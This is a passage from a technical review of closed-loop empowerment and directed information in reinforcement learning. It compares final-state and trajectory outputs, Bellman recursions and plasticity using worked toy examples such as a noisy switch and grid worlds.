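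Much of this list is redundant when the agent sees the full state and only the final state counts. What happens next depends only on the current state and the next action, so for any policy that uses the history, there is a possibly randomised one that uses only the current state and the step number and gives the same final-state probabilities. Randomising doesn't increase empowerment, so deterministic policies that use only the state and step number are enough. The ten-step switch has $2\times 4^9=524,288$ such policies, which a computer can handle.

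A slightly larger world has far more policies. Suppose that in the open grid with its five actions, a move sometimes takes the agent to a different neighbouring cell from the one intended. The agent may be in any of 5 cells after one move and any of 13 after two. A three-move policy must therefore specify an action for the start, for each of the 5 cells and for each of the 13, which gives $5^{1+5+13}$ (about 19 trillion) policies, compared with only 125 fixed sequences. A fourth move raises the number of policies to about $6\times10^{30}$.

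Tatikonda and Mitter avoid listing the code-functions by using directed information to rewrite the problem in terms of the probability of each next symbol given the past. This approach measures the information that reaches the sequence of outputs. When only the final state matters, it helps to consider the outcomes that the policies can produce, since many policies produce the same one.

### Capacity as a radius

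Each policy produces a probability distribution over final states. With three possible final states, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty of ending in one state. The points that an agent can reach from $s_0$ form a polygon inside the triangle. Every point between two reachable points is also reachable, because the agent can choose at random between the policies that produce them. With more final states, the polygon becomes a polytope, its counterpart in higher dimensions.

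Relative entropy measures how far a distribution $p$ stands out from a distribution $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

This is the quantity $d$ that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes for each input. It isn't an ordinary distance, since swapping $p$ and $q$ changes it, but it can play the part of one here. Write $p_\pi$ for the outcome distribution of policy $\pi$. Capacity is then

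$$\mathcal{E}^{\mathrm{cl}}_n(s_0)=\min_q\max_\pi D(p_\pi\,\|\,q).$$

In the formula, $q$ is the centre that minimises the distance to the farthest reachable distribution, and the capacity is that distance, the radius.

The reason is a short identity. If $\bar p$ is the average outcome distribution under some choice of policy probabilities, then for any $q$

$$\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,D(p_\pi\,\|\,q)=I(\Pi;S_n\mid s_0)+D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

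The last term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most the average distance to $q$, which is at most the largest distance. At the maximum, every policy in use is equally far from $\bar p$ and no policy is farther, so choosing $q=\bar p$ makes the largest distance equal to the capacity.

For the two-step switch, the reachable set is the range of probabilities of "on" from 0.1 to 0.9. Its centre is 0.5, and each end is 0.531 bits away. The constant policies give probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82, each 0.320 bits from the centre. Seeing the switch before the last action therefore widens the range of probabilities that the agent can produce.

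Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used this picture to study algorithms that learn a set of skills without a reward. Their process has no fixed horizon, and each policy corresponds to its discounted state occupancy, the probabilities of finding the agent in each state when the run stops, if it stops with a fixed probability at every step. They also start from a distribution of initial states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* keeps the random stopping time but computes a separate radius for each starting state, so a state has high potential empowerment when the set reachable from it has a large radius.

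Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the skills that maximise mutual information lie at vertices of the polytope, all equally far from the centre. A policy inside the polytope is closer to the centre than some vertex, so it gets zero probability. Each distinct skill adds a condition on the centre, because it must lie at the same distance as the others, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ skills are enough to fix both the centre and the distance. There are therefore at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ distinct skills, unless further vertices happen to lie at exactly the same distance, although the polytope may have as many as $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ vertices. There can also be fewer skills than the bound allows, as in one of their three-state examples, which uses only two.

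Keshet and colleagues note that Shannon's channel needs no more strategies than it has outputs, so with a fixed horizon a similar bound holds without any condition on the vertices. Suppose a large set of policies achieves the capacity, and hold its average outcome distribution fixed. The mutual information is then a constant minus $\sum_\pi p(\pi)H(S_n\mid\pi,s_0)$, which is linear in the policy probabilities. Keeping the average fixed imposes one linear equation for each final state. A linear problem of this kind always has a best solution with no more nonzero probabilities than equations, so if $N$ final states are possible, some set of at most $N$ policies achieves the capacity. The switch needs two policies at any horizon, and the three-move grid needs at most 25 of its 19 trillion policies.

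These few policies do not cover everything useful the agent can do. Eysenbach and colleagues show that every vertex is the best policy for some reward, but the set that maximises mutual information may leave out most of them. An agent that learned only the policies in that set could lack the best policy for a task, even if its closed-loop empowerment was correct.

The bound also doesn't identify which policies to use. Given a reward for ending in each state, a Bellman recursion finds the best policy without listing the others. But the rewards that would lead to the capacity-achieving policies are unknown at the start. Kramer describes a corresponding difficulty with code-functions, where finding the few that matter can be a hard search even for short blocks.

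## Directed information from actions to observations

Closed-loop empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many possible policies. When the outcome is the whole sequence of states rather than just the last one, we can work with actions instead of policies. This requires a different measure, directed information, because the actions of an agent with feedback carry information about the world even when they don't affect it.

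### The copying agent

Suppose an agent has two buttons and a lamp. At each step the agent presses a button, and then a fair coin toss alone decides whether the lamp is lit. After an arbitrary first press, the agent always presses the button that matches the lamp's last state. Anyone with a list of $n$ presses can then read off the first $n-1$ states of the lamp, so the presses and the states share $n-1$ bits of mutual information, or 9 bits over ten steps, even though the agent has no influence on the lamp.

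*Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems* (Derpich, Silva and Østergaard, 2013) gives the general result that if every input repeats the previous output, the mutual information between inputs and outputs equals the entropy of all the outputs except the last. James Massey used this case in 1990 to argue for a new measure, directed information.

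Splitting the mutual information state by state shows where it goes wrong:

$$I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,S_1,\ldots,S_n\mid s_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,S_t\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1},s_0).$$

The term for $S_t$ includes actions that the agent took after $S_t$ occurred. In the lamp example, the next press copies $S_t$ and so reveals it. Tatikonda and Mitter quote Massey's remark that "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity".

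Massey's directed information leaves the later actions out:

$$I(A\to S\mid s_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\ldots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1},s_0).$$

Each term is the information that the actions up to step $t$ give about $S_t$ once the earlier states are known. For the copying agent, the earlier states determine every press after the first, and $S_t$ depends on a fresh coin toss, so every term is zero.

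The formula depends on how the steps are numbered. Here $A_t$ comes just before $S_t$ and may affect it. Many papers on reinforcement learning instead write $A_t$ for the action that the agent takes after seeing $S_t$. With that numbering, the formula as written would count the copying agent's press as a cause of the state it copies, and would give the full entropy of the lamp. Derpich and colleagues therefore shift the index so that each term includes only inputs that had time to affect the output.

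The information that directed information leaves out flows the other way, from states to actions. James and Peter Massey proved in 2005 that the two flows add up to the mutual information:

$$I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;S_1,\ldots,S_n\mid s_0)=I(A\to S\mid s_0)+\sum_{t=2}^{n}I(S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1};\,A_t\mid A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1},s_0).$$

For the copying agent, the directed information is 0 bits from actions to states and $n-1$ bits from states to actions. If an agent fixes its actions in advance, no information flows from states to actions, so the directed information from actions to states equals the mutual information and the open-loop calculations need no correction.

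An agent can influence its environment even when the directed information from its actions to states is zero. In the noisy switch example, an accident flips the switch with probability 0.1 after each action. An agent that tries to keep the switch on, flipping it only when it is off, will have it on after 90% of the steps, entirely because of its actions. Yet the directed information from actions to states is zero. The earlier states determine each action, so the action adds no further information about the next state. Derpich and colleagues prove more generally that if the channel's noise is the only randomness in the loop, the directed information through the channel is zero, however strongly its inputs affect its outputs. Directed information can therefore measure an agent's influence only when the observer cannot predict its actions with certainty.

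### How directed information entered the subject

Klyubin dealt with feedback before anyone in the field used Massey's measure. According to *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010), Klyubin didn't know of Massey's work but reached an equivalent quantity by adding an external variable $Z$ as the source of the information that the agent injects into the world. The agent may respond to what it sees, but only information about $Z$ counts as its influence. The copying agent scores zero because its presses contain no information about $Z$.

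A theorem by Derpich and colleagues explains why the two approaches agree. If every random signal that enters the loop outside the channel is independent of the channel's noise, the directed information from the channel's input to its output equals the mutual information between those outside signals and the output. When $Z$ contains all the agent's randomness, the outside signal is $Z$. If the agent also uses randomness that is not part of $Z$, the directed information can be larger than the mutual information between $Z$ and the output.

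Capdepuy's doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire replaced $Z$ with directed information. It distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop use of a channel, and actions that an agent picks independently of one another from actions that form a sequence. With two actions, this gives four cases: the second action may depend on nothing, on the first action, on the state in between, or on both. Each case allows a different set $P$ of input distributions, and the capacity for trajectory output is

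$$\max_{P} I(A\to S\mid s_0).$$

Like *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Capdepuy distinguishes potential from actual influence. The agent that keeps the switch on sends no information, even though it has a channel with a capacity of 0.531 bits at every step. Capdepuy also notes that control here means injecting information into the future, whereas control theorists often use the word to mean reducing the uncertainty of a process.

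The thesis presents the closed-loop definition for completeness. Its experiments use single actions or channels without feedback, where ordinary mutual information is enough, so they don't test how much difference the closed-loop definition makes.

### From policies back to actions

The most general of Capdepuy's four cases lets each action depend on all earlier actions and states. The allowed inputs are the distributions that have the form

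$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(a_t\mid a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},\,s_0,\ldots,s_{t-1}).$$

Maximising over $p(a_1,\ldots,a_n\mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)$, which looks similar to a feedback policy, would be a mistake. Tatikonda and Mitter point out that this would let an action depend on states that have not occurred yet. A receiver would use this distribution to infer the actions from a completed record of states.

$V_n(s_0)$ denotes the maximum directed information over the causal distributions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form of empowerment to score the influence of a person who watches the world while acting in it. They note that the maximum always exists and is at most $n\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits, since each of the $n$ actions can contribute at most $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits. *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (Permuter, Asnani and Weissman, 2013) shows that the allowed distributions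 form a polyhedron and that directed information is concave on it, so any local maximum a search finds is also the global maximum.

Tatikonda and Mitter prove that this maximum is the same as a capacity over policies:

$$V_n(s_0)=\max_{p(\pi)}I(\Pi;\,S_1,\ldots,S_n\mid s_0).$$

Their argument runs in both directions. Start with an agent that picks a policy $\Pi$ before the first step. Someone who knows the policy and the states so far can work out every action so far. Beyond those actions, the policy gives no information about the next state, because the world responds to what the agent does and not to what it would have done after some other history. Therefore

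$$H(S_t\mid \Pi,S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1},s_0)=H(S_t\mid A_1,\ldots,A_t,S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1},s_0).$$

Subtracting each side from $H(S_t\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1},s_0)$ and adding up the steps gives $I(\Pi;S_1,\ldots,S_n\mid s_0)$ on the left and the directed information on the right.

Conversely, given any causal distribution on actions, the agent can make all its random choices before the first step and then follow the resulting deterministic policy, without changing the probabilities of actions and states. Both sides can therefore reach the same values, so their maxima are equal.

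Directed information is therefore a closed-loop form of empowerment. The equality relies on the observer seeing every state. If the observer sees only the final state, it lacks the intermediate states needed to work out the actions, and the proof fails.

### When feedback adds nothing

A channel is memoryless if each output depends only on the current input. Suppose the agent has a lamp with an "on" button and an "off" button, and each works nine times in ten, whatever the lamp was doing before. Then $S_t$ depends on $A_t$ alone, and each term of the directed information satisfies

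$$I(A_1,\ldots,A_t;S_t\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1})\le H(S_t)-H(S_t\mid A_t)=I(A_t;S_t)\le C,$$

where $C$ is the one-step capacity, 0.531 bits here. The total is at most $nC$. An agent that never looks at the lamp reaches this limit by choosing each button with probability one half, so feedback can't improve on it. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Feedback Does Not Increase the Capacity of Approximately Memoryless Surjective POST Channels*, describe this theorem of Shannon's as one of the most celebrated in information theory. Capdepuy adds that feedback can still make the encoding simpler.

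When the channel has memory, the sender may be able to use what it sees to choose its next input. Permuter and colleagues give an example with two inputs, one of which always arrives intact while the other is flipped half the time. At each step, a fair coin toss determines which input is unreliable, and the receiver sees the result. A sender who can't see it does best by using both inputs equally, conveying about 0.311 bits per step. If feedback reveals the result for the coming step, the sender can use the unreliable input only two-fifths of the time and convey 0.322 bits.

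Feedback does not always increase the capacity of a channel with memory. The same researchers study channels in which the previous output is the state, which they call POST channels. For an agent that sees the state, with trajectory output, the world is a channel of this type. One example is a lamp for which a request to leave it as it is always succeeds and a request to change it succeeds half the time. An agent that sees the lamp can convey 0.322 bits per step by asking for a change two-fifths of the time. Permuter and colleagues expected feedback to help here until their numerical results suggested otherwise, and they then proved that the capacity is the same without it. A sender who sees nothing can choose inputs that give the lamp's sequence of states the same probabilities as the best policy with feedback, which is enough to match the capacity.

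Permuter and colleagues also show that feedback can increase the capacity of other POST channels. Zhang and colleagues find that feedback does not change the capacity of almost all channels that are close to memoryless and have at least as many inputs as outputs. Both papers consider the number of bits per step in the long run, when the starting state no longer matters, and assume that the receiver sees every output, so their results do not contradict the large gain from feedback at the noisy switch with final-state output.

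Feedback may also make the capacity easier to compute. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the capacity of a POST channel without feedback is a limit over increasingly long sequences. With feedback, under mild conditions, it reduces to a convex problem that involves one input, one output and the previous output. With trajectory output and a visible state, feedback therefore simplifies the computation of empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues had expected it to complicate.

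### A recursion for worlds the agent can see

Suppose the agent sees the state and the world is Markov, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Then

$$\begin{aligned}I(A_1,\ldots,A_t;S_t\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1},s_0)&=H(S_t\mid S_1,\ldots,S_{t-1},s_0)-H(S_t\mid S_{t-1},A_t)\\&\le H(S_t\mid S_{t-1},s_0)-H(S_t\mid S_{t-1},A_t)\\&=I(A_t;S_t\mid S_{t-1},s_0).\end{aligned}$$

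The inequality holds because ignoring the older states cannot reduce the uncertainty about $S_t$. It becomes an equality if the agent chooses its action from the current state and the step number alone. This restriction does not lower the maximum. For any policy that uses older history, there is a policy that meets the restriction and gives each action the same overall probability in each state at each step, and the right-hand side is the same for both. The agent therefore only has to maximise a sum of one-step terms, each depending on the current state and the action probabilities there.

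A Bellman recursion can do this. With $V_0(s)=0$ for every state,

$$V_k(s)=\max_{p(a)}\Big[I(A;S'\mid s)+\sum_a p(a)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big].$$

The bracket contains both the information that the next action puts into the next state and the expected value of the remaining $k-1$ steps. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best action probabilities as before, except that it multiplies the probability of each action by $2^{d(a)+v(a)}$ instead of $2^{d(a)}$, where $v(a)$ is the expected value of $V_{k-1}$ after action $a$.

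At the noisy switch, both states have the same future value, so the agent only has to maximise the information at each step, and $V_k=0.531\,k$ bits. In the open grid with noisy moves, a three-move calculation requires one maximisation over five actions for each combination of step and reachable state, or $1+5+13=19$ in total. A search through policies would have to cover 19 trillion candidates.

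In a deterministic world, the recursion counts trajectories. Each action leads to a single state, so choosing action probabilities amounts to choosing a probability for each possible successor. The maximum is

$$V_k(s)=\log_2\sum_{s'}2^{V_{k-1}(s')},$$

where the sum runs over the distinct successors of $s$. If $N_k(s)$ is the number of different state sequences of length $k$ that can start from $s$, then $N_k(s)=\sum_{s'}N_{k-1}(s')$, which is the same recursion. Hence $V_k(s)=\log_2N_k(s)$. Two actions with the same successor count once, but two routes to the same place count separately if they pass through different states on the way.

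For example, suppose an agent stands at a junction. Going left leads to a state it cannot leave, and going right leads to a room from which it can reach four different states. There are five possible two-step trajectories, so $V_2=\log_25=2.32$ bits. The agent achieves this value by going left with probability 0.2. The choice of direction then carries only 0.72 bits, but four times out of five a choice worth 2 bits follows. Going left half the time would increase the first choice to 1 bit but reduce the total to 2 bits.

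Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, derived this recursion and a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to solve it. They tested it on choosing where to put a firehouse in a grid city so that a fire engine can reach every block quickly on average. In a city without walls, the block with the highest directed information also had the shortest average distance to the others. In a city with walls, the maps of directed information and average distance looked similar. This suggests that the two are related, but directed information does not measure distance. If moves are deterministic, it measures how many routes lead out of a block, and central blocks have more routes because fewer walls and edges block the way.

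Tiomkin and Tishby also drop the time index to describe behaviour over an infinite horizon. Their equation has no discount factor, so in a city where the fire engine can always keep moving, the total grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. They stop the computation when the relative change falls below one in a million, so the totals depend on when it stops. The differences between blocks can still converge, and the firehouse problem depends on those differences.

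Mylonas and Moreno-Bote reported that empowerment lacked a Bellman recursion, but they computed it for fixed action sequences with only the final state as output. The recursion above works because the agent can react to each new state, and because the observer also sees each state and does not have to infer it from the final one.

### Plasticity, the flow in the other direction

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) applies directed information in both directions between an agent's actions and its observations. It defines the agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, which measures how much what it sees affects what it does. In neuroscience, plasticity is the ability of neural circuits to change with experience, and machine learning researchers study how networks lose the ability to keep learning.

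Massey's definition needs two sequences of equal length that begin at the start of time. To measure plasticity during part of an agent's life, Abel and colleagues generalise it to arbitrary windows. The information from actions $a$ to $b$ to observations $c$ to $d$ is

$$I(A_{a:b}\to O_{c:d})=\sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d}I\big(A_{a:\min(b,i)};\,O_i\mid A_{1:a-1},\,O_{1:i-1}\big).$$

Conditioning on actions before the window removes a possible confounder. If the agent's first action determined both its third action and the fourth observation, the two would be correlated even if the third action had no effect on that observation. If every action in the window comes after the observations, the measure is zero.

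Empowerment is the maximum directed information from actions to observations over a set of agents. Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions for one agent, maximized over a set of environments. Abel and colleagues treat an agent as a rule that turns histories into actions and an environment as a rule that turns histories into observations. Swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns each into the other, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, and her influence on his play equals his plasticity.

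Abel and colleagues also state that their measure reduces to Klyubin's when the agent fixes its actions in advance. This is true only if the outcome is the whole trajectory. For two moves in the open grid, their formula gives $\log_2 25=4.64$ bits, while Klyubin's definition, which uses only the final reading, gives $\log_2 13=3.70$ bits.

#### The trade-off

The Masseys' conservation law extends to windows, so for a given agent and environment, empowerment and plasticity over the same pair of windows add up to a mutual information. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. Over the same $n$ steps,

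$$I(A\to O)+I(O\to A)\le n\min(\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\log_2|\mathcal{O}|),$$

where $|\mathcal{O}|$ is the number of possible observations. The printed theorem has $b-a$ in place of the number of steps, which is $b-a+1$ for a window that includes both ends. With a window of one step, the printed limit would be zero, although a reliable switch carries 1 bit.

A corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever, illustrates the trade-off. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and chance alone sets the light. The lever becomes more reliable with each room to the right, and in the last room it controls the light completely. As a mouse moves right, it gains control over the light but can get less new information from it, and in the last room it gets none.

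*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) derives a similar budget for an agent and a world that exchange information through a finite interface. In one case, an agent that maximises only empowerment chooses a distractor it can set freely and learns nothing about the question it needs to answer.

Despite this trade-off, an agent well below the limit can increase both flows at once, and an agent can alternate between periods of learning and control. The limit also applies to what one agent actually does in one environment, which may be far from the most it could do. At the noisy switch, an agent that acts at random has an empowerment of 0.531 bits per step and no plasticity. The agent that keeps the switch on has no empowerment and, after its first action, a plasticity of 0.469 bits per step, because each of its actions shows whether an accident has just happened.

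Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its past actions already determine what it will observe. Even a robot that steers around a maze by sight would have none. They accept that this may seem puzzling, and suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory or beliefs instead. By the mirror result, a deterministic agent has zero empowerment in every environment if empowerment is measured for that agent alone, without a maximum over other agents. They also suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. If empowerment means the information flow that the system itself produces, no deterministic system could qualify, however capable. The criterion makes more sense if empowerment means what the system could do under some other policy.

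#### A Bellman equation for plasticity

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) gives a way to train an agent to be as plastic as possible. The one-step reward is $I(S_t;A_{t+1}\mid S_{t-1},A_t)$, the amount of information the new state gives about the agent's next action, given the previous state and action. Tiomkin and Tishby used the same term in 2017 for the opposite purpose. They looked for the smallest flow of information from world to agent that would still let the agent reach a goal, and found that an agent in a maze needed the most information at the entrance to a narrow door.

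Lucas and Precup's equation assigns a value to each state-action pair, because the agent's responses to the possible next states have to differ from one another to be informative. The agent must therefore choose these responses jointly, which can mean comparing $|\mathcal{A}|^{m}$ combinations for $m$ possible next states. Lucas and Precup shorten the search with dynamic programming and prove that repeated updates converge when future rewards are discounted.

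They also prove that some deterministic policy always maximizes plasticity. Empowerment, by contrast, requires the agent to vary its actions, since otherwise they carry no information. In a test world with two states and two actions, the most plastic policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Empowerment was zero because the policy was deterministic, so the agent's actions may still have had an effect.

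In a larger test, the agent could enter either a room where it moved as it chose or a room where every action took it to a random place. It went to the random room because each new position there was a surprise it could respond to, even though there was nothing to learn. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) warns that high plasticity may reflect reactive control rather than learning. It recommends reporting plasticity together with a measure of how much the agent's parameters change or how many learning steps it takes. The agent that keeps the noisy switch on would score zero on both measures, since it responds to the noise by a fixed rule.

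## Final state or whole trajectory as the output

"Closed-loop empowerment" can refer to several quantities, all of which let the agent respond to what it observes. They differ in what the receiver sees when trying to work out the agent's choice from the outcome. For the noisy switch over ten steps, the value is 0.531 bits if the receiver sees only the final state and 5.31 bits if the receiver sees the whole trajectory.

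The change in output from a final state to a whole trajectory is easy to overlook because researchers made it at the same time as they added feedback. Lucas and Precup describe Capdepuy as extending Klyubin's framework "by incorporating a feedback loop", but in the formulas they give, Klyubin's output is a single state and Capdepuy's is a sequence of observations. Comparing the two values therefore mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of a different output.

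### Four conventions

Klyubin and colleagues used the reading after the last action as the output, and Gregor and colleagues use the state in which an option ends. Some recent work on control, such as *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, still uses the final state. Tiomkin and Tishby, Abel and colleagues, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use every state or observation along the trajectory. *Efficient Empowerment* uses a horizon of only one step.

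Ji and colleagues give the receiver one future state, $S_+$, picked at a random time. The probability of picking the state $t$ steps ahead is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. They do not give the receiver the value of $t$.

The table applies each convention to the noisy switch, which is initially off. The final-state and trajectory conventions use a horizon of ten steps. The random-time convention uses $\gamma=0.9$, which makes the average delay ten steps.

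| What the receiver sees | Closed-loop quantity | Switch, fixed sequences (bits) | Switch, policies (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | $\max I(\Pi;S_n\mid s_0)$ | 0.008 | 0.531 |
| Every state | $\max I(\Pi;S_1,\ldots,S_n\mid s_0)$ | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Next state only | $\max I(A_1;S_1\mid s_0)$ | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| State at a random discounted time | $\max I(\Pi;S_+\mid s_0)$ | 0.060 | 0.531 |

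A receiver who sees every state can compare each one with the state before. If the switch changed, the agent probably flipped it, and if it didn't, the agent probably left it alone. This guess is wrong only when an accident happened at that step, which has probability 0.1. Earlier accidents don't affect the guess because the receiver has already seen their results. Each action is therefore a separate use of a channel that carries 0.531 bits, and ten actions carry 5.31 bits. The agent gains nothing by looking at the switch, since the receiver's observations are enough.

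With the final state as output, feedback raised the switch's empowerment from 0.008 to 0.531 bits. With the whole trajectory as output, empowerment rises to 5.31 bits because the receiver has more information, and fixed sequences reach this full value without feedback. Using the final state as output, Gregor and colleagues showed that fixed sequences can severely underestimate empowerment in a random world, and concluded that one should not use them even to measure it.

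The random discounted time makes no difference to an agent with feedback at the switch, because the policies "keep it on" and "keep it off" each succeed 90% of the time at every step. Without feedback, the agent's best way to turn the switch on is to flip it once and then leave it. The chance that it is on starts at 0.9, drifts towards one half, and averages 0.643 over the random time, which gives 0.060 bits. This is more than the 0.008 bits for the tenth state because the random time often falls early, before many accidents have happened.

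In other worlds, observing the state early loses information. Suppose an agent's first move always takes it to a fork, and on its second move it chooses one of two rooms that it can't leave. The final state after two or more steps shows which room the agent chose, so empowerment is 1 bit, and using the whole trajectory gives the same value. With $\gamma=0.9$, the receiver sees the agent at the fork with probability 0.1 and learns nothing about its choice, so the value is 0.9 bits.

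### Feedback that helps under both conventions

A two-step example shows that feedback can help whether the receiver sees only the final state or the whole trajectory.

An agent's first action has no effect. The agent then lands in a red or a blue cell with equal probability and sees the colour before choosing among four actions. In a red cell, actions 1 and 2 lead to two different places, and actions 3 and 4 lead to a trap. In a blue cell, actions 3 and 4 lead to two further places, and actions 1 and 2 lead to the same trap.

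In the first case, the receiver sees the colour of the cell and where the agent ends up. An agent that must choose its action before seeing the colour does best by giving all four actions equal probability. Half the time it reaches one of the four places, which identifies the action and conveys 2 bits. The other half it ends in the trap, but the colour still shows which pair the action came from, which conveys 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits. An agent that sees the colour before acting can choose among three outcomes in either cell, the two places and the trap, so it conveys $\log_2 3=1.585$ bits.

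Now let the receiver see only the final state. Without feedback, reaching a place still conveys 2 bits, but the trap conveys nothing because any of the four actions may have led there. Open-loop empowerment is therefore 1 bit. With feedback, the agent can pick one of three policies:

- go to the lower-numbered action's place (action 1 in red, 3 in blue);
- go to the higher-numbered action's place (action 2 in red, 4 in blue);
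- go to the trap.

No two of these policies share a final state, so the receiver can always tell which one the agent followed, and the value is again 1.585 bits. Under these policies, the colour of the cell does not affect the message.

Feedback adds 0.585 bits of empowerment when the output is the final state, but only 0.085 bits when it is the whole trajectory. The trap counts as a full third outcome in both cases because empowerment does not depend on whether an outcome is desirable.

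Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call closed-loop empowerment with trajectory output the "most generous" choice. For a given horizon, it is at least as large as the other three combinations of policies or fixed sequences with either output, because the final state is part of the trajectory and every fixed sequence is also a policy. Policies with final-state output can give higher or lower empowerment than fixed sequences with trajectory output. In the coloured cells, the policies give 1.585 bits and the fixed sequences give 1.5, while at the switch over ten steps, the policies give 0.531 bits and the fixed sequences give 5.31.

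### When the receiver misses the middle state

In the coloured cells, policies could convey as much information through the final state as through the whole trajectory, but only because the four places were different. If different choices in different circumstances can lead to the same final state, some of the information may be lost whichever policies the agent chooses.

Suppose the first action again has no effect, and chance then puts the agent in state $a$, $b$ or $c$, each with probability one third. The agent sees the state and goes left or right:

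| Middle state | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 2 |
| $c$ | 2 | 0 |

A receiver who sees both the middle and the final state always knows which way the agent went. Using the whole trajectory as the output therefore gives an empowerment of 1 bit, with or without feedback.

If the agent chooses left or right in advance, either choice leads to 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The final state therefore carries no information about the choice, and open-loop empowerment is zero. With feedback, the agent can aim for a particular final state but can't always reach it. For example, an agent aiming for 0 succeeds from $a$ and $c$, but from $b$ it can reach only 1 or 2.

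No policy can reach the same final state from all three middle states. The most predictable policies therefore end in one state two thirds of the time and in another the remaining third, which leaves $h(1/3)=0.918$ bits of uncertainty about the final state. The total uncertainty about the final state is at most $\log_2 3=1.585$ bits, so empowerment can't exceed the difference, which is exactly $2/3$ of a bit. The agent achieves this limit by choosing 0, 1 or 2 as its target with equal probability. When it can't reach the target, it goes to the next number up, or to 0 if the target is 2.

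So the agent has 1 bit of influence if the receiver saw the middle state and $2/3$ of a bit if it did not. The agent can make full use of its observations in both cases, so the difference of $1/3$ of a bit comes only from what the receiver saw.

### What Capdepuy's formula assumes

Capdepuy gives separate formulas for the two outputs, which the thesis calls "non-interleaved" (final state) and "interleaved" (every state). For two actions and the final state, the quantity to maximise is

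$$I(A_1;S_2\mid s_0)+I(A_2;S_2\mid S_1,A_1,s_0).$$

The formula's second term conditions on the middle state $S_1$, even though $S_1$ is not part of the output. This treats the receiver as if it has access to $S_1$ when it infers the second action from the final state.

In the three-state example, the first action has no effect, so an agent can set the first term to zero. The second term is 1 bit if the agent goes left or right with equal probability, since the middle and final states together show which way it went. No other way of choosing the actions gives a higher total, so Capdepuy's formula gives 1 bit. This is the same value as when the output is the whole trajectory, whereas policies can convey only $2/3$ of a bit through the final state alone.

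A footnote in the thesis explains why Capdepuy would not have seen this as a problem. The agent is both sender and receiver, so any information about the state of the channel is available to both or to neither. An agent that remembers the middle state can recover the whole bit. The formula is wrong for an outside observer who sees only the final state, or for an agent that has forgotten how it got there. For them it gives an upper limit over two steps, because telling a receiver the middle state can't reduce what it learns about the policy.

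The more general formula of Abel and colleagues allows an output window containing just the last observation. It then becomes

$$I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,O_n\mid O_1,\ldots,O_{n-1}),$$

which conditions on every earlier observation. In the three-state example this also gives 1 bit. But the same conditioning can make the value too low. For two moves on the open grid, the formula gives $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits, while the final cell can convey $\log_2 13=3.70$ bits. Once the observation after the first move is known, the first move can contribute nothing more, even though it helps determine where the agent ends up. Capdepuy's formula avoids this error because its first term doesn't condition on the middle state, and it gives the correct 3.70 bits.

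A third formula takes the intermediate states out of the condition and counts them together with the actions as the input. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define process empowerment as the maximum, over policies with feedback, of

$$I(A_1,\ldots,A_n,S_1,\ldots,S_{n-1};\,S_n\mid s_0).$$

For two steps, the chain rule splits this into three parts:

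$$I(A_1;S_2\mid s_0)+I(S_1;S_2\mid A_1,s_0)+I(A_2;S_2\mid S_1,A_1,s_0).$$

The first and last parts are Capdepuy's. The middle part is the information that the middle state gives about the final state beyond what the first action gave, and it can come entirely from chance. In the three-state example, the middle state and the second action together determine the final state, so process empowerment is $\log_2 3=1.585$ bits. The value would be the same if the agent had no control and the world stayed in whichever of the three states it had reached by chance.

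Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of process noise. They chose it because a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it. As a purer alternative, they suggest averaging over the intermediate states inside the logarithm, while still letting the actions depend on them. If that average uses the joint distribution of states and actions, the result is the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the final state. But this measure again gives an agent credit for copying. If chance permanently sets a lamp at the first step, an agent whose second press copies the lamp's state would score 1 bit. Using the policy as the input avoids this problem.

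Capdepuy's formula, process empowerment and the capacity from policies to the final state all give 0.531 bits for the noisy switch. Agreement on such a simple example is therefore weak evidence that two definitions measure the same thing.

### Choosing an output

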